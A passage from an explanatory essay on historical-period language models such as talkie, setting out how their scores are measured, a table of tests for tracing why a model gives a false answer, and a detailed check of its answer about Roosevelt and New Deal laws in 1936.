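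A model passes under likelihood scoring if it gives the right answer a higher probability than each of the wrong answers listed. Suppose it gives "Duke of Anjou" a probability of 10 percent, four other listed titles 2 percent each, and spreads the remaining 82 percent over unlisted titles. It passes, but if it writes an answer by sampling from those probabilities, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. Modern models can also give a long Victorian sentence a low probability because of its phrasing, even when its content is right, and some did worse than chance on the gaps for this reason. In free generation, models benefit from following instructions and, in the case of the newest ones, from reasoning at length before answering.

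Underwood and colleagues therefore treat the scores as measures of different things. Likelihood measures how closely a model reflects the probabilities of period writing, which is what a researcher needs to study how attitudes varied. Free generation measures whether the model can produce at least one suitable reply. Free generation is the better guide to the errors a user would see when typing a question into a chat window.

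Even so, talkie's score of 22.6 percent on knowledge does not measure how often it invents facts. For 62 of the 234 questions in this group, the correct reply is "insufficient information", because the answer was not yet known in the period. One is about the ferrite rod antenna, from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio manual, about two decades too early. A program that gave this reply to every question would score about 26 percent, slightly more than talkie.

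### Tests for one false answer

To find out why a model gave a particular false answer, an investigator has to vary one thing at a time. The table lists six tests that anyone with the corpus, the base model and the tuned model could run.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus for the false claim | Found | Copied error or leaked text | Whether that page produced the answer |
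| | Not found | Invention or faulty reasoning | Whether the search missed a misspelling or another wording |
| Count mentions of the true fact | None | Gap in the corpus | Whether the model could have inferred the fact |
| | Few | Failure to store or to recall | Which of the two |
| | Many | Recall, reasoning or tuning | Which of the three |
| Rephrase the question | Right answer appears | Failure of recall, or unfamiliar wording | Whether the new wording gave a hint |
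| Put a passage with the fact in the prompt | Right answer appears | Fact missing or not recalled | Which of the two |
| | Answer still wrong | Faulty reasoning, or habits from tuning | Which of the two |
| Ask the same question many times | Answers vary | Guessing | Whether the model holds the fact weakly |
| | Same wrong answer | Copied error or false rule | Whether tuning made a guess more frequent |
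| Compare base and tuned models | Both make the error | Corpus or pretraining | Which of the two |
| | Only the tuned model does | Tuning | Whether the base model understood the task |

Searching for the source of an error depends on access to the training text. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, object that talkie's builders have not released their training sources, so outsiders can't search its corpus for a claim. Even with full access, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the source is absent. TypewriterLM stated that a "Conference of Nations" in Washington set up the International Labour Organization in 1919, six years after the model's cutoff. The answer is partly wrong, because the Treaty of Versailles created the organisation, but its first conference did meet in Washington that year. Since the year and city are both right, the best explanation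 is that text from after the cutoff leaked into the corpus, although Luo and colleagues have not traced the answer to a page.

Giving the model the original text only up to the fact, as described earlier for Hale's obituary, is a better test of storage than counting mentions or supplying a passage that states the fact. Counting mentions can't separate weak storage from poor recall, because a fact that appears rarely usually also appears in few wordings. If the prompt includes a passage that states the fact, the model may copy the answer whether or not it had stored it.

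Repeated sampling is the easiest test and needs no access to the corpus. Benjamin Breen, a historian who tried talkie before its release, asked it "what year is it?" 100 times for Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* The median answer was around 1860. When he asked who was president, one reply named Hoover and another named Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Someone who saw only the Buchanan reply might have concluded that talkie had learned nothing about the twentieth century.

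Sampling would also help explain an answer from talkie that a reader posted in a comment on Res Obscura. talkie wrote that the poet Wallace Stevens was born at Chelsea, Massachusetts, in 1881, and had published several volumes of verse. Stevens was born in Reading, Pennsylvania, in 1879, and had published one volume by 1930. The reader called "several volumes" an anachronism, since Stevens's second came out in 1936. If so, the phrase came from leakage, but "several volumes of verse" is also a stock phrase about poets. If asking talkie the same question repeatedly produced a different birthplace each time, guessing would be the likelier cause of the whole answer.

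Comparing the base and tuned models can mislead when the base model fails only because it hasn't practised answering questions. The chat version of talkie recalled far more events than the base version on HISTORY-EVENT, yet it did much worse on Chronologic's knowledge questions when scored by likelihood. A fairer test is to give the base model an unfinished sentence and measure the probability it assigns to each ending. Breen's impression was that the base model knows the 1920s well, while the chat version sounds more like a late Victorian parlour, which he attributes to the etiquette books used in tuning.

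### The president in 1936

Levine and colleagues printed one answer from talkie that contains both true and false statements about events after 1930. Someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. The answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, "from 1933 to 1937", and three laws. It dated the National Recovery Act to 1933, and both the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, with the banking act "amended in 1936".

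Each claim needs checking against a document, because even experts find it hard to judge such text by how plausible it seems. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked three experts whether passages written by models could have come from 1914. The experts agreed 79.4 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent expected by chance, and often had to look things up. For talkie's answer, the *United States Statutes at Large*, the official edition of the country's laws, gives the dates of the acts, and the Twentieth Amendment fixes the end of Roosevelt's first term.

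| talkie's claim | Historical record | Explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt was president in 1936 | True. He served from 4 March 1933 until he died on 12 April 1945 | Leakage | Well supported |
| His presidency ended in 1937 | False. His first term ended on 20 January 1937 and his second began | First-term text, a list of separate terms, or a four-year pattern | Conjecture |
| National Recovery Act, 1933 | True, under a common short name. He signed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933 | Leakage | Well supported |
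| Agricultural Adjustment Act, 1935 | False. He signed it on 12 May 1933, and amendments to it on 24 August 1935 | Date of the amendments, or a guess | Conjecture |
| Emergency Banking Act, 1935 | False. He signed it on 9 March 1933, and a separate Banking Act on 23 August 1935 | Two acts confused | Conjecture |
| Amended in 1936 | Unresolved, since the answer doesn't say what changed | None | Open |

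The names of the acts point to leakage, because no writer of 1930 could have known them. Roosevelt's name alone would not prove it, since he won a second term as governor of New York in November 1930 and newspapers were already discussing him as a candidate for president. Luo and colleagues report further evidence from an earlier test, in which talkie correctly dated the start of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of reforms, to 1933. The same answer included the false statement that Congress had passed a bill creating a "national economic council". France had set up a council of that name in 1925, so talkie may have filled a gap in its knowledge with a phrase from its own period, though this too is conjecture.

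It is less certain how the later knowledge reached talkie. Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering of the pretraining corpus, but talkie's tuning included conversations with a modern model, which could also have supplied the knowledge. Testing the base model could help distinguish between these sources. If it gave the words "Agricultural Adjustment Act" a high probability in a sentence about Roosevelt's farm policy, the pretraining text would be the likely source. An investigator would first need to know which model to test, because Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to the released 13-billion-parameter model in their caption but to an earlier 7-billion-parameter one in their main text.

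The wrong end date has at least three possible explanations, and further questions could narrow them down. Asking who was president in 1938 and 1942 would show whether talkie's knowledge stops with Roosevelt's first term. Levine and colleagues say that the released model knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so that model's corpus must include some text from the 1940s or later. To test whether talkie fills in a standard four-year term, the investigator could ask about Ulysses Grant, who served from 1869 to 1877, well within the period the corpus was meant to cover. If talkie often answered "1869 to 1873", it would probably be doing the same for Roosevelt. But a reference book that lists each term separately could produce the same error for both men, so the investigator would also have to search the corpus for such lists.

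For the farm act, the investigator could ask talkie for the date 100 times without mentioning 1936. Answers scattered across the 1930s would suggest that the original answer was a guess, perhaps influenced by the year in the question. If nearly every answer was 1935, talkie more likely learned that date from text. The amendments and the Banking Act became law within a day of each other, so a single passage about August 1935 might have led to both wrong dates. Even finding that passage would not separate the two causes, because it could be accurate and talkie could still have attached its date to the original act.

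Giving talkie the opening of the 1933 statute, including its date, would test whether it can extract the year from the text correctly. If it answered 1933, misreading would be an unlikely cause of the original error, but a missing fact, a failure of recall or a competing date could still explain it.

Outsiders can do part of the search because talkie's sources include Harvard's scanned books, which have a public release. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* that leaked into TypewriterLM came from the same collection, and any volumes of it there from 1933 to 1936 would probably mention these acts. Finding one would identify a possible source, but only talkie's builders can check whether it passed their filter. To show that it caused the wrong date, they would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the error disappeared.
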